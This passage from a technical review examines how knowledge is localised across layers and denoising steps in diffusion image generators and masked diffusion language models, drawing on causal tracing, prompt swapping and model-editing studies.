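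*FreeU* changed the strength of the two routes instead of swapping them. Where the UNet's second half joins main-path features to skip features, it multiplied the main-path features by a factor $b$ and the skip features by a factor $s$. Raising $b$ visibly improved the images from Stable Diffusion, while changing $s$ had a negligible effect on their quality. In a frequency analysis, the skip features consisted largely of high-frequency information, meaning edges and textures. Raising $b$ suppressed high frequencies in the finished image, an effect interpreted in the paper as stronger denoising. Raising it too far made textures overly smooth, so the final method amplifies only half of the main path's channels and weakens the low frequencies in the skip features. In a study with 35 participants, images made this way received most of the votes for image quality and for match with the prompt.

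These results are hard to reconcile with the photograph experiment. Smooth colour is a low-frequency property, so if skip features carry mainly edges and textures, they are an unlikely source for the first photograph's colours. Scaling is also a weak test of what a route carries, because an image can keep its quality when $s$ changes and still lose some of a painter's style, which the scaling experiment did not measure.

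Still, a rough division of labour could explain one tracing result. Restoring the first self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion brought back style but not objects. That layer's output feeds the skip connections that end closest to the UNet's output. If those connections carry texture, restoring the layer would pass Van Gogh's brushwork almost directly to the UNet's prediction. The UNet's shape may therefore help determine which layers carry which attribute, but this would not mean that it spreads any single attribute across layers. The h-space experiments do not show how knowledge tied to a word is distributed either, because they used models without captions.

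### Locating concepts in diffusion transformers

A more direct approach is to remove the UNet. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, by Arman Zarei and colleagues, covers three image generators built from transformer blocks: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. All three still denoise in steps and can draw on the caption at many depths, much as Stable Diffusion does.

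The researchers did not use causal tracing. They ranked the blocks by attention contribution, which measures how much a caption token adds to the image tokens in a given block. For image token $i$ and caption token $j$,

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\; v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2$$

The sum runs over the block's $H$ attention heads. In each head, $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is image token $i$'s attention weight on caption token $j$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the caption token's value vector, and $W^{h}_{o}$ is the matrix that projects that vector into the image stream, where it is added. The contribution is the length of the summed vector, so a token with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight if its projected value vector is long enough. With a single head, a weight of 0.2 on a projected vector of length 10 gives a contribution of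 2, while a weight of 0.8 on one of length 1 gives 0.8.

To score each block for a concept such as Albert Einstein, the researchers average the contribution of his name's tokens over all image tokens and over many prompts and random seeds. The $K$ highest-scoring blocks are the candidates.

The score alone shows only that a block takes in a lot from the name, so the researchers test the candidates with prompt swapping, using neutral captions that replace "the Batman" with "a character", for instance. They judge whether the concept has gone using the CLIP score, LLaVA (a model that answers questions about images) and, for painters, CSD (a measure of stylistic similarity). The test set covers 1,108 artists' styles and far fewer celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and sensitive subjects.

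In SANA, mostly the same few blocks ranked highest for different concepts. In PixArt-α, the top-ranked blocks varied more, although some recurred often. The researchers describe knowledge as highly concentrated in SANA and more diffuse in PixArt-α. However, the comparison always selects 40% of a model's blocks, which is 4 in SANA and about 11 in PixArt-α, so it shows how consistently different concepts use the same blocks, not how few blocks a single concept needs.

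The swaps give better evidence on that point. In PixArt-α, giving a neutral caption to only four of the 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12, almost half of the model. The styles of Patrick Caulfield and James Turrell disappeared after very few. GPT-4o, given lists of the artists grouped by number of blocks, described the styles that needed few blocks as more abstract and simple, and those that needed many as more detailed and textured. This only suggests a link between detail and the number of blocks, because nobody had rated the styles independently. The model may also have learned Van Gogh's style so well that mentioning it in a few blocks is enough to produce it.

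Results also differ by kind of concept. In FLUX, swapping the caption in the top blocks removed celebrities, landmarks and copyrighted characters much more effectively than animals. For copyrighted characters, swapping it in two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score. The researchers conclude that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely, but the neutral captions may account for some of the difference, because they can still produce the animal being removed. "An animal standing on a mountain cliff" has a fair chance of producing something like a panther, whereas "a character walking through a desert" is unlikely to produce Batman.

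The attention score's accuracy in finding the right blocks is a separate question. In PixArt-α, the researchers also tried every window of six adjacent blocks, much as LocoGen does for UNets.

| Six blocks chosen by | Fall in CLIP score (from 0.2255) | Fall in CSD score (from 0.8481) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
| Best window of adjacent blocks | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

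Selecting blocks by attention score achieves about 85% of the effect of the best window and is some 28 times faster. Any six blocks could have been selected, including those in the best window, so the shortfall shows that the score does not rank blocks in their true order of importance. The number of blocks that a style needs according to this ranking is therefore an upper limit.

Swapping captions also isolates the caption's effect less well in FLUX than in PixArt-α. PixArt-α has a fixed encoding of the caption, which the experimenter can replace in any block. FLUX keeps the caption in a separate stream that changes from block to block. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that the text and image streams interact through joint attention in FLUX's double-stream blocks, so the text stream can pick up information from the image. To make the swap, the researchers run the model a second time with the neutral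 caption and copy that run's text stream into the chosen blocks. The copied stream can therefore contain traces of a different image as well as a different caption. FLUX also uses a pooled embedding, which summarises the whole caption, to adjust the computation inside the blocks. Replacing only the text stream still lets the original caption affect the image through this embedding, which could make some concepts look more widely spread than they are.

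### Transformers and UNets under the same kind of test

Attention contribution and prompt swapping both show where the caption enters the model, not which layers carry the image as it forms. The fair comparison for these transformers is therefore with prompt swapping in UNets, as in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

| Generator | Denoiser | Layers or blocks that receive the caption | Swapped to suppress a painter's style | Share |
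| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | UNet | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| SD-XL | UNet | 70 | 3 to 5 | 4–7% |
| DeepFloyd | UNet | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| PixArt-α, about 80% of artists | Transformer | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| PixArt-α, Van Gogh | Transformer | 28 | about 12 | 43% |

PixArt-α doesn't need a smaller share than the others, as it should if UNets dispersed knowledge and plain stacks concentrated it, and for Van Gogh it needs a far larger one. However, the criteria were not equally strict. For PixArt-α, a style counted as removed when the swap worked about as well as leaving the style out of the prompt. In the UNets, the researchers widened the window until the CLIP score stopped falling, and human raters saw most of the resulting style changes as partial. A stricter test would probably raise the figures for the UNets. The table is therefore poor evidence that UNets are more concentrated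 than transformers, but it doesn't support the opposite view either.

The results of Staniszewski and colleagues for written words also do not divide by architecture, since a single layer stood out in both a UNet (DeepFloyd) and a transformer (Stable Diffusion 3).

Knowledge in diffusion transformers thus ranges from rather concentrated to rather diffuse, even between concepts in the same model. It can be dispersed in a denoiser that is not a UNet, and the causal tracing results for SD-XL and DeepFloyd showed that a UNet does not guarantee dispersal.

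None of this isolates the effect of architecture, because the generators differ in other ways too. PixArt-α encodes its captions with T5, and SANA uses a small language model. The generators also differ in training and depth, so a tenth of the blocks is one block in SANA and almost six in FLUX. Any of these differences could explain why knowledge looks more concentrated in SANA than in PixArt-α.

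### Restoring and removing activations in a transformer denoiser

The closest work to causal tracing in a diffusion transformer is *Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026), which studied WaLa, a model that reconstructs a 3D surface from a sparse set of points on it. Moving the points very slightly can break the reconstructed object into hundreds of separate pieces. The researchers took a run that failed in this way and replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run that produced a whole object.

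WaLa has 32 blocks, runs for eight denoising steps and takes in the points through two types of layer in each block, which makes 512 places to test. Only the output of the cross-attention layer in block 4 at the first step repaired the object. A wider search over 4,864 activations found others that helped, but they carried the same signal further along, and none restored the shape's full quality. The block 4 activation is thus sufficient for the repair, but damaging it is not enough to cause the failure, since the object stayed whole when the researchers put the damaged activation into a healthy run.

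This is far more concentrated than what Basu and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's UNet, even though WaLa's denoiser also receives its condition at every depth. But the failure concerns geometry rather than knowledge about a subject. The points in the two runs are also almost identical, and the model is close to a tipping point between a whole object and a broken one, so a single repair can decide the outcome. Noise on the words "van gogh" does much more damage. WaLa's denoiser is described as "U-ViT-style", but Plattner and colleagues write it as a plain chain of 32 blocks, so it does not test the effect of long skip connections.

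*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a removal test on FLUX, a text-to-image transformer. When block 18 adds nothing to any of the 4,096 image patches and the remaining blocks run as usual, the concept under study, such as a facial expression or a season, disappears from the image. Block 18 is therefore necessary in these cases, but other blocks may be just as necessary.

The same experiments give us reason to be cautious about attention contribution. A few patches in block 18 have updates about a hundred times as large as the median, yet removing one of them has no visible effect. Attention contribution is also a measure of size, averaged over image tokens. If the caption's contributions have similar outliers, which nobody seems to have checked, a block could rank highly because of patches that hardly matter to the picture.

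The direct test of the skip-connection argument would be to trace the same concepts in two denoisers that differ only in their skip connections. Suitable pairs exist. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) trains a 28-block U-ViT with and without skip connections, and *i1* (2026) varies which layers they start from and how far they reach. *U-REPA* (2025) adds skip connections and downsampling to a DiT separately, whereas a normal UNet always combines the two. These experiments compare image quality or training speed, and no published study seems to have traced knowledge in such a pair. If skip connections disperse knowledge, the version that has them should show causal blocks in more places. The calculation for the 13-block U-ViT instead predicts that restoring whole states should work less well with skip connections, and worst of all in the middle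 of the network.

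## Denoising text: evidence from masked diffusion language models

The image generators compared so far all denoise in steps, so comparing them can't show whether denoising itself disperses knowledge. Masked diffusion language models allow a more controlled test, because they denoise text with a plain stack of transformer blocks like GPT's and can complete the same factual prompts. If denoising disperses knowledge, these models should lack the early MLP site that Meng and colleagues found at the last subject token.

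### How a model denoises text

Masked diffusion hides tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. As Park and Jo describe it, each training example starts with a random number $t$ between 0 and 1. The training procedure replaces each token of a text with a special mask token with probability $t$, and the model predicts all the missing tokens at once. If $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ the damaged one, $L$ the number of tokens and $M$ the mask token, training minimises

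$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = M]\;\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = M]$ is 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so only predictions for masked tokens count toward the loss. Few tokens are masked when $t$ is low, and the factor $1/t$ compensates by giving each of them more weight.

The model might receive the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle" as "The Space ___ is in downtown ___" and have to recover "Needle" and "Seattle". Another random mask might hide the building and leave the city, so the model, unlike GPT, is trained on the fact in both directions.

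To generate an answer, the model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks. It predicts a token for every mask, and the sampler usually keeps the predictions with the highest probability. The process repeats with those tokens in place until no masks are left. If the sampler fills one position per step, an answer takes one pass per token.

A masked diffusion language model passes only the filled-in tokens from one step to the next, whereas an image generator passes on the whole latent. The language model recomputes all its activations at each step.

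Masked diffusion models differ from GPT in more than denoising. They have no causal mask, so "Space" can attend to later words such as "Needle" and "downtown". They also have a different training objective, and their training histories vary. LLaDA learned masked diffusion from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and was then trained further as a denoiser.

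### The early site in matched pairs

Park and Jo traced LLaMA-3 8B alongside LLaDA 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B alongside Dream 7B, with each pair matched in size and number of layers. Starting from 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected, they kept for each model those with a single-token answer that it predicted correctly. They followed the original procedure closely, including the noise and the ten-layer windows. For the diffusion models, they added eight masks after the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first mask in a single pass.

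All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. But the early peak was much lower in the diffusion models. A difference in confidence could have explained this, because facts that a model completes with a higher probability tend to show a larger effect, and LLaMA's average probability was 0.71 compared with LLaDA's 0.54. Park and Jo therefore compared facts with similar clean probabilities. The table gives the peak normalised effect in four of their nine probability ranges.

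| Clean probability of the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68% | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in all nine ranges. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Some ranges contain only 30 to 60 facts for a given model, so individual values are noisy.

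Two other methods picked out the same layers in the diffusion models. One uses gradients to estimate how much each MLP output contributes to the answer. The other, knockout, sets ten adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls. Their layer rankings correlated with the tracing results at 0.90 and 0.95 in LLaDA, and at 0.98 for both methods in Dream. Tracing shows that restoring the early site can recover the answer, and knockout shows that the MLPs there are also needed to produce it.

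Park and Jo traced three more pairs of models and found similar results. One of the diffusion models, the small DiffuGPT, peaked at the first subject token instead of the last, but still in early layers.

### Why the peak might be lower

Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. A lower peak is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

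Bidirectional attention could lower the peak even if the MLPs work as they do in GPT. In GPT, the causal mask lets only the last token of the subject's name attend to the whole name, and it keeps any words before the name clean. In LLaDA, every token of the name can attend to the whole name, and the noise can reach every word of the prompt in the first layer. Repairing one position therefore fixes a smaller share of the damage. The effect would then be spread over more positions but the same number of layers. Restoring all the subject tokens together in both models of a pair would test this explanation. If it is right, the gap between the models should shrink.

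How much the noise damages each model could also matter, since Park and Jo matched the clean probabilities but not the corrupted ones. Suppose two models both give the right answer a probability of 0.5, or a logit of 0. Noise lowers the logit to −3 in one model and −6 in the other, and a restoration recovers half of the drop in each. The normalised effect is 30% in the first model and 9% in the second, because the sigmoid function that converts logits to probabilities is nearly flat at low values. If the noise damages LLaDA more than LLaMA, this would account for some of the gap.

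Training probably contributes as well. Dream and LLaDA both denoise and attend in both directions, yet in almost every range Dream keeps a larger share of its partner's peak than LLaDA does of its own partner's. Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited some of Qwen's concentration. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two partners also differ from each other.

### Masking the subject in LLaDA

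*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* corrupts the input by masking tokens instead of adding noise. The clean input masks only the object of the fact, and the corrupted input masks the subject as well. LLaDA was trained on both kinds of input, which addresses Zhang and Nanda's concern that noise puts a model into unfamiliar states. The researchers also restored activations at all the subject tokens together.

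When they restored a window of ten layers at a time, the effect of the MLPs peaked at layers 0 to 8 and again at layers 18 to 25. When they restored one layer at a time, only the attention in layer 0 had a sizeable effect, about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. No single MLP exceeded about 0.03. They then restored different parts of the early block.

| Restored at the subject tokens | Effect recovered |
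| --- | --- |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

Restoring the eight MLPs together recovers 0.781, while their separate effects add up to at most about 0.24. The joint effect is therefore at least three times the sum, compared with at most 1.75 times in Zhang and Nanda's tests on GPT-2 XL. The MLPs at the early site matter as a group, so a search for one decisive layer would have missed them.

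The researchers argue that the early MLPs look up the fact using what layer-0 attention has supplied. The table is compatible with this but doesn't establish it. The separate effects of the attention layer and the eight MLPs add up to 1.019, slightly more than their joint effect, so restoring them together adds nothing beyond the sum of their separate effects. This is as expected, because the clean MLP outputs already include whatever the clean attention layer contributed.

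The late peak came from stacking layers in a window. Restoring all the late MLPs recovered only 0.207, compared with 0.917 for the early ones. The researchers also restored the full hidden states in one block while holding those in the other at their corrupted values. Restoring the late block worked just as well with the early block held corrupted (1.012), but restoring the early block recovered almost nothing with the late block held corrupted (0.019). The late layers therefore pass on the result of earlier processing, which reaches the answer position only at about layers 25 to 28 of 32.

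The number of LLaDA layers that count as causal also depends heavily on what the experimenter restores. Restoring the full hidden state of the subject tokens after any one layer from about 1 to 24 recovered between 0.7 and 0.9 of the effect, so a threshold like the one Basu and colleagues used could classify three quarters of the network as causal. With the same model, facts and corruption, hardly any layer would qualify if the experimenter restored single MLP outputs instead.

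These figures are not comparable with Park and Jo's, because the corruption differs and the restoration covers the whole name. Still, one would expect this almost complete recovery if LLaDA spreads information about a subject over all the subject's tokens. But nobody traced an autoregressive model in the same way, and the effects in such a model might rise just as much when the whole name is restored.

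### What the subject tokens take in

Layer-0 attention stands out in LLaDA, so the researchers tested what it contributes. They let the subject tokens attend to only one group of tokens at a time in that layer and measured how much of the layer's effect of 0.238 remained. The layer kept 84% of its effect when subject tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, 21% when they could attend only to other subject tokens, and 3% when each could attend only to itself. The 84% figure has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, but it is well above the others.

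*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* concludes from this that LLaDA mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's representation before the early MLPs look up the fact. GPT cannot do this in "The Space Needle is in downtown", because the relation comes after the subject. But in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", most of the relation comes first, so GPT's subject tokens have access to it too. The difference between the two kinds of model therefore depends partly on word order.

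The 84% figure is hard to explain. The relation words are visible in both the clean and the corrupted run, and at layer 0 they are still plain embeddings, so they are identical in both. A subject token can therefore draw information about the subject from them only through how it divides its attention among those words. It is unclear how so little information could restore a fifth of the answer's lost probability. Perhaps this information makes answers of the right kind more likely without identifying the subject.

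Another experiment supports the mixing more directly. The researchers took the representation of a name in a question and used it to search for the matching statement among four. All four were about the same person or thing, but each gave a different relation. When the researchers removed what layer 0 had taken from the relation words, accuracy in choosing the relation fell to chance, while the name still matched every time. Substituting another relation's contribution steered the search towards that relation.

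The early site also moves when the task is reversed. When LLaDA has to predict the subject from the object, the object's tokens show the early MLP effect and the strong layer-0 attention. Dream's subject tokens show a similar pattern to LLaDA's, but the strong early attention extends over layers 0 to 5.

If the lookup depends on how the sentence is worded, an edit made for one wording should carry over poorly to others. The researchers edited the MLP in layer 7 to make the model give a new answer. Edits based on the original wording worked for 54% of paraphrases in LLaDA and 72% in Dream. Adding versions of the sentence with parts of the relation masked raised these rates to 68% and 99%. The early MLP is therefore useful for editing in these models, but the representation that reaches it varies with the question's wording.

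### Edits that fail halfway through an answer

Park and Jo also tested the early site by editing weights there with an adapted version of MEMIT, which changes the MLPs in several adjacent layers and can insert many facts at once. Edits worked best at the last subject token and less well at the first, and success dropped sharply after the subject. In DiffuLLaMA, for example, edits succeeded 96% of the time at the last subject token, 65% at the first, 33% just after the subject and 0% at the answer position.

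The best layers for editing were again in the early-to-middle range, but they didn't always match the tracing results closely. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in later layers where tracing showed little effect.

These tests mostly used one-token answers. For longer answers, Park and Jo edited 200 facts at each length and found a large difference between the two kinds of model.

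| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

The edit had prepared the diffusion models to predict an answer when all its tokens were masked. During generation, they also have to predict the remaining tokens after some have been filled in. To isolate this change, the researchers took cases in which LLaDA predicted every token of the new answer correctly when all were masked, then filled in the correct first token. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of these cases, depending on the length of the answer. One edit was supposed to produce "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", but the model wrote "dance".

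Park and Jo then included partly filled answers when they computed the edit. For four-token answers in LLaDA, success rose from 27% to 73%. This version also used more optimisation steps, but those alone raised success only to 39%. Without the correction, only 25% of four-token edits succeeded even when the model filled in the answer from left to right, as GPT does.

Attention in both directions is a likely reason that edits fail in LLaDA. In GPT, the subject's representation stays the same while the answer grows, because the subject cannot attend to later tokens. In LLaDA, each new answer token can change the representation that reaches the edited MLPs. Denoising in steps therefore affects whether an edit survives, even though the edit is made in the same kind of place as in GPT. A gap remained after the correction, so this is probably not the only cause.

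### Converting a model into a denoiser

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines what changes when an autoregressive model becomes a diffusion model. It compares Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA. In each pair, the second is a diffusion model that started from the weights of the first.

They treated each network as a graph in which edges connect attention heads and MLPs. They used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the change in output when a crucial detail of the prompt changes, and kept the 1,000 strongest edges per model. They used four tasks and, for each pair of models, analysed only the examples that both solved.

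In the names task, the model completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to". In the years task, it gives a year later than one in the prompt. In the arithmetic task, it combines given numbers to reach a target, and in the infilling task, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. The table gives the overlap, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either set. It also gives the average layer, weighted by the strength of the contributions.

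| Task | Pair | Overlap | Average layer before conversion | Average layer after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Years | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
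| Infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means about 320 of the 1,000 edges are the same, while 0.008 means about 16. Performance on the names task depends largely on the shared edges. Removing them reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. For arithmetic, the important components moved to early layers. Disabling the top early components lowered the converted model's accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while disabling control components lowered it to 89.4%.

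Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old circuits when the preceding text is enough to give the answer, and reorganises them when the answer depends on constraints across the whole sequence. The depth figures mostly support this, although the years task also moved towards earlier layers. The overlaps fit the conclusion less well, since Dream shares more edges with Qwen on infilling than on names.

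The number of denoising steps had little effect on depth in the years task, where Dream's average layer stayed between 14.4 and 14.9 with two, four or eight steps. The infilling results are harder to explain. The main analysis, with three steps in Dream, gave an average layer of 3.8, but separate tests with two and four steps gave about 10.6. The shift is towards earlier layers in every case, but its size is uncertain.

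None of the four tasks involves recalling a fact from training, so they cannot confirm what happens to the early MLP site. They show that a model can become a denoiser and still keep important parts of its old circuits. Individual components specialised less after conversion. In the names task, a measure of how strongly components amplify a name had a median of about 0.9 in both autoregressive models, but 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. This fits the lower tracing peaks that Park and Jo found. Kong and colleagues cannot say which change was responsible, because conversion simultaneously altered the objective, the training data and the way the model generates text.

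### One pass or the whole sequence

LLaDA and Dream both have the early MLP site, so training a model to denoise does not by itself remove it. The site's peak is weaker in these models, but it is unknown how much of that is due to denoising. Bidirectional attention is at least as plausible a cause, since it changes how widely corruption spreads and which tokens carry the whole name. Comparing masked diffusion models that differ only in whether they use GPT's causal mask would help separate the two possible causes.

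However, Park and Jo and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* both measure the probability of a masked answer in one pass, rather than tracing a full denoising sequence. Park and Jo chose one pass because several steps would mix the contributions of different layers, but that mixing is how iterative denoising might disperse knowledge. Both sets of results therefore test models that have learned to denoise, but not the effect of repeated steps.

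Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, traced LLaDA over eight denoising steps. They added noise to the subject throughout, restored one activation at one layer and one step, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose at later steps. Restoring the full hidden state had the most effect in layers 8 to 19 at steps 1 and 2, counting from 0. Restoring the MLP or attention activation alone had a much smaller effect. They conclude that facts are in the residual stream across a band of layers and that LLaDA lacks the early MLP site found in GPT.

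This is weak evidence against the early site. The results are averages over only eight facts about invented authors. The researchers also restored one layer at a time, and in both GPT-2 XL and LLaDA a single MLP has little effect even when a group of MLPs has a large one. A strong effect in the hidden state could also occur because early MLPs put the fact there.

Yao and colleagues report that edits at the early site either damaged the model badly or changed nothing, whereas Park and Jo's edits there succeeded for more than 90% of CounterFact prompts. Yao and colleagues wanted the model to forget facts, while Park and Jo wanted it to give new answers and had adapted the editing method to masked inputs.

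The score that Yao and colleagues used also makes the timing harder to interpret. In LLaDA, a restoration can affect later steps only by changing which tokens the model fills in. A peak at steps 1 and 2 may therefore show when the model settles on the important words, which need not be when it retrieves the fact. In image generators, a restoration can affect later steps through any small change to the latent, so iteration has much more opportunity to spread the restoration's effects.

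## Denoising images: which steps carry the prompt's content

Most experiments on iterative denoising in image generators change what the model receives at some steps, without distinguishing between layers. Only a few vary the layer and the step at the same time.

### How repetition could spread an effect

A denoiser applies the same weights at every step to a latent that gets less noisy, which could make content look spread over layers in two ways. First, a layer may function differently when the latent is mostly noise than when the picture is nearly finished, so different layers could supply Van Gogh's style at different steps. Second, each step's output latent is the next step's input, so whatever one layer adds at one step can reach every layer at the next.

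Basu and colleagues restored each layer at every step and scored the finished image, so each score combines the layer's effects across all steps. Two invented networks illustrate what such a score misses. Both have four layers and run for four steps, and the layers' contributions to a style add up. In the rotating network, layer 1 supplies four units of style at step 1 only, layer 2 supplies four at step 2 only, and so on. In the even network, every layer supplies one unit at every step.

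| Restored | Rotating network | Even network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer at every step | 4 | 4 |
| All layers at one step | 4 | 4 |
| One layer at one step | 4 or 0 | 1 |

Restoring a layer at every step gives the same score for every layer in both networks, so both look distributed, even though a single layer in the rotating network carries all the prompt's content at any given step. Varying only the step doesn't distinguish the two networks either. Telling them apart requires restoring each layer at each step separately, which for a 70-layer UNet run for 50 steps means 3,500 restorations per caption instead of 70.

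Real contributions aren't simply additive, because a restoration at step 1 also changes the latent. Its final score therefore depends partly on how the later steps transform that change.

### Changing or dropping the prompt part-way

In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) switched from one prompt to another during denoising. When the second prompt covered only the last 7% of the steps, the image did not visibly change. When it covered the last 30%, a lion and honey replaced the original lemur and cards, but the first prompt still had some influence. When it covered the last 60%, the image followed the second prompt alone. (One sentence in the paper assigns these percentages to the first prompt, which doesn't fit the results it describes.) The evidence is a single row of example images, without scores.

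The same paper shows that the model's cross-attention to the text is strong at high noise levels and weak at low ones, where most of the attention goes to a null token that carries no text. Balaji and colleagues concluded that one set of weights has to perform quite different tasks during a denoising run, and they trained separate denoisers for different noise levels. This improved the match between images and prompts.

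Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 25 steps and replaced the prompt with an empty one for either the first 10 steps or the last 15. Their example image of an astronaut on a horse stayed essentially the same without the prompt in the last 15 steps, but changed markedly without it in the first 10.

They also compared image quality on the MS-COCO dataset using FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Dropping the caption late gave a slightly better FID than keeping it, but dropping it early gave a worse FID than generating images with no guidance at all. FID does not measure whether an image matches its caption, so the astronaut picture is more direct evidence on that point, though it is only one picture.

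Dropping the caption also turns guidance off, because the sampler then combines two identical predictions and their difference is zero. For the last 15 steps, the model was only denoising what was already in the latent. The astronaut was still in the final image, so the latent already contained him by step 10.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why the first 40% of the steps were enough to fix the image in Stable Diffusion 2.1, while in *eDiff-I* a new prompt overrode everything from those steps. The models and samplers differ, so equal shares of steps need not mean equal noise levels. The interventions also differ. An empty caption lets the model continue with the picture it has, while a second prompt steers it towards different content. Content can be settled enough to persist without the original prompt and still change under a new one. Basu and colleagues corrupted the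 caption with noise, which is probably closer to an empty caption than to a competing one.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the outputs of cross-attention change between consecutive steps, averaged over all layers and 1,000 captions. The change approached zero within five to ten steps. They used this to speed up generation by storing each cross-attention layer's output at a chosen step and reusing it from then on. Storing the outputs at step 10 improved Stable Diffusion 2.1's FID from 22.6 to 21.3. For the transformer PixArt-α, it improved FID on MS-COCO but worsened it from 9.7 to 11.3 on another dataset, where FID recovered when the outputs were stored at step 15 instead. The results with empty captions are stronger evidence that the model can do without the text, because a stored output still contains information from the caption.

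Self-attention showed the opposite pattern. Reusing old self-attention outputs did little harm in the early steps and more in the later ones. But reuse only tests whether an output has to keep changing. When Liu and colleagues removed self-attention altogether, the images deteriorated badly.

The earliest steps seem to matter most for the layout. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) averaged Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps over all layers and found that the map for a word already had the object's outline at step 40, counting down from 50. When Staniszewski and colleagues changed the words written on a sign, the new word came out more accurately and the rest of the image changed less if they waited until after the first steps to insert it. They began inserting it at timestep 46 in SD-XL, 26 in Stable Diffusion 3 and 48 in DeepFloyd.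 If these numbers count down to zero, as is usual, they waited only a few steps.

### Critical windows

Some features of an image become fixed within a very short part of the run. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, measured this by adding noise to a finished image for some number of steps and then denoising it again. If the background stays the same, that much noise did not erase it. If the background changes, the model had to choose it again during the second run.

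They did this with 250 images of cars and 200 portraits of laboratory technicians from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and used CLIP to label each feature before and after.

| Feature | Noise steps between which agreement fell | Steps in a full run | Fall in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background of the car | 480 to 490 | 500 | 25% |
| Size of the car | 470 to 490 | 500 | 15% |
| Colour of the car | 450 to 470 | 500 | less sharp, no figure given |
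| Sex of the technician | 80 to 84 | 100 | from over 80% to about 50% |

Generation runs from high noise to low, so the model determines the background and the car's size before the car's colour. The interval for the background is 2% of the run, or about one step in a 50-step run, so a trace that restores a layer at every step may include only one step that determines the background.

Li and Chen explain such windows with clusters of data. In the simplest case, each cluster is a Gaussian with variance 1. Adding noise for a time $t$ shrinks the distance $D$ between two cluster centres to $e^{-t}D$, while the spread of each cluster stays the same. The clusters merge when this distance is about 1, which gives

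$$t \approx \ln D$$

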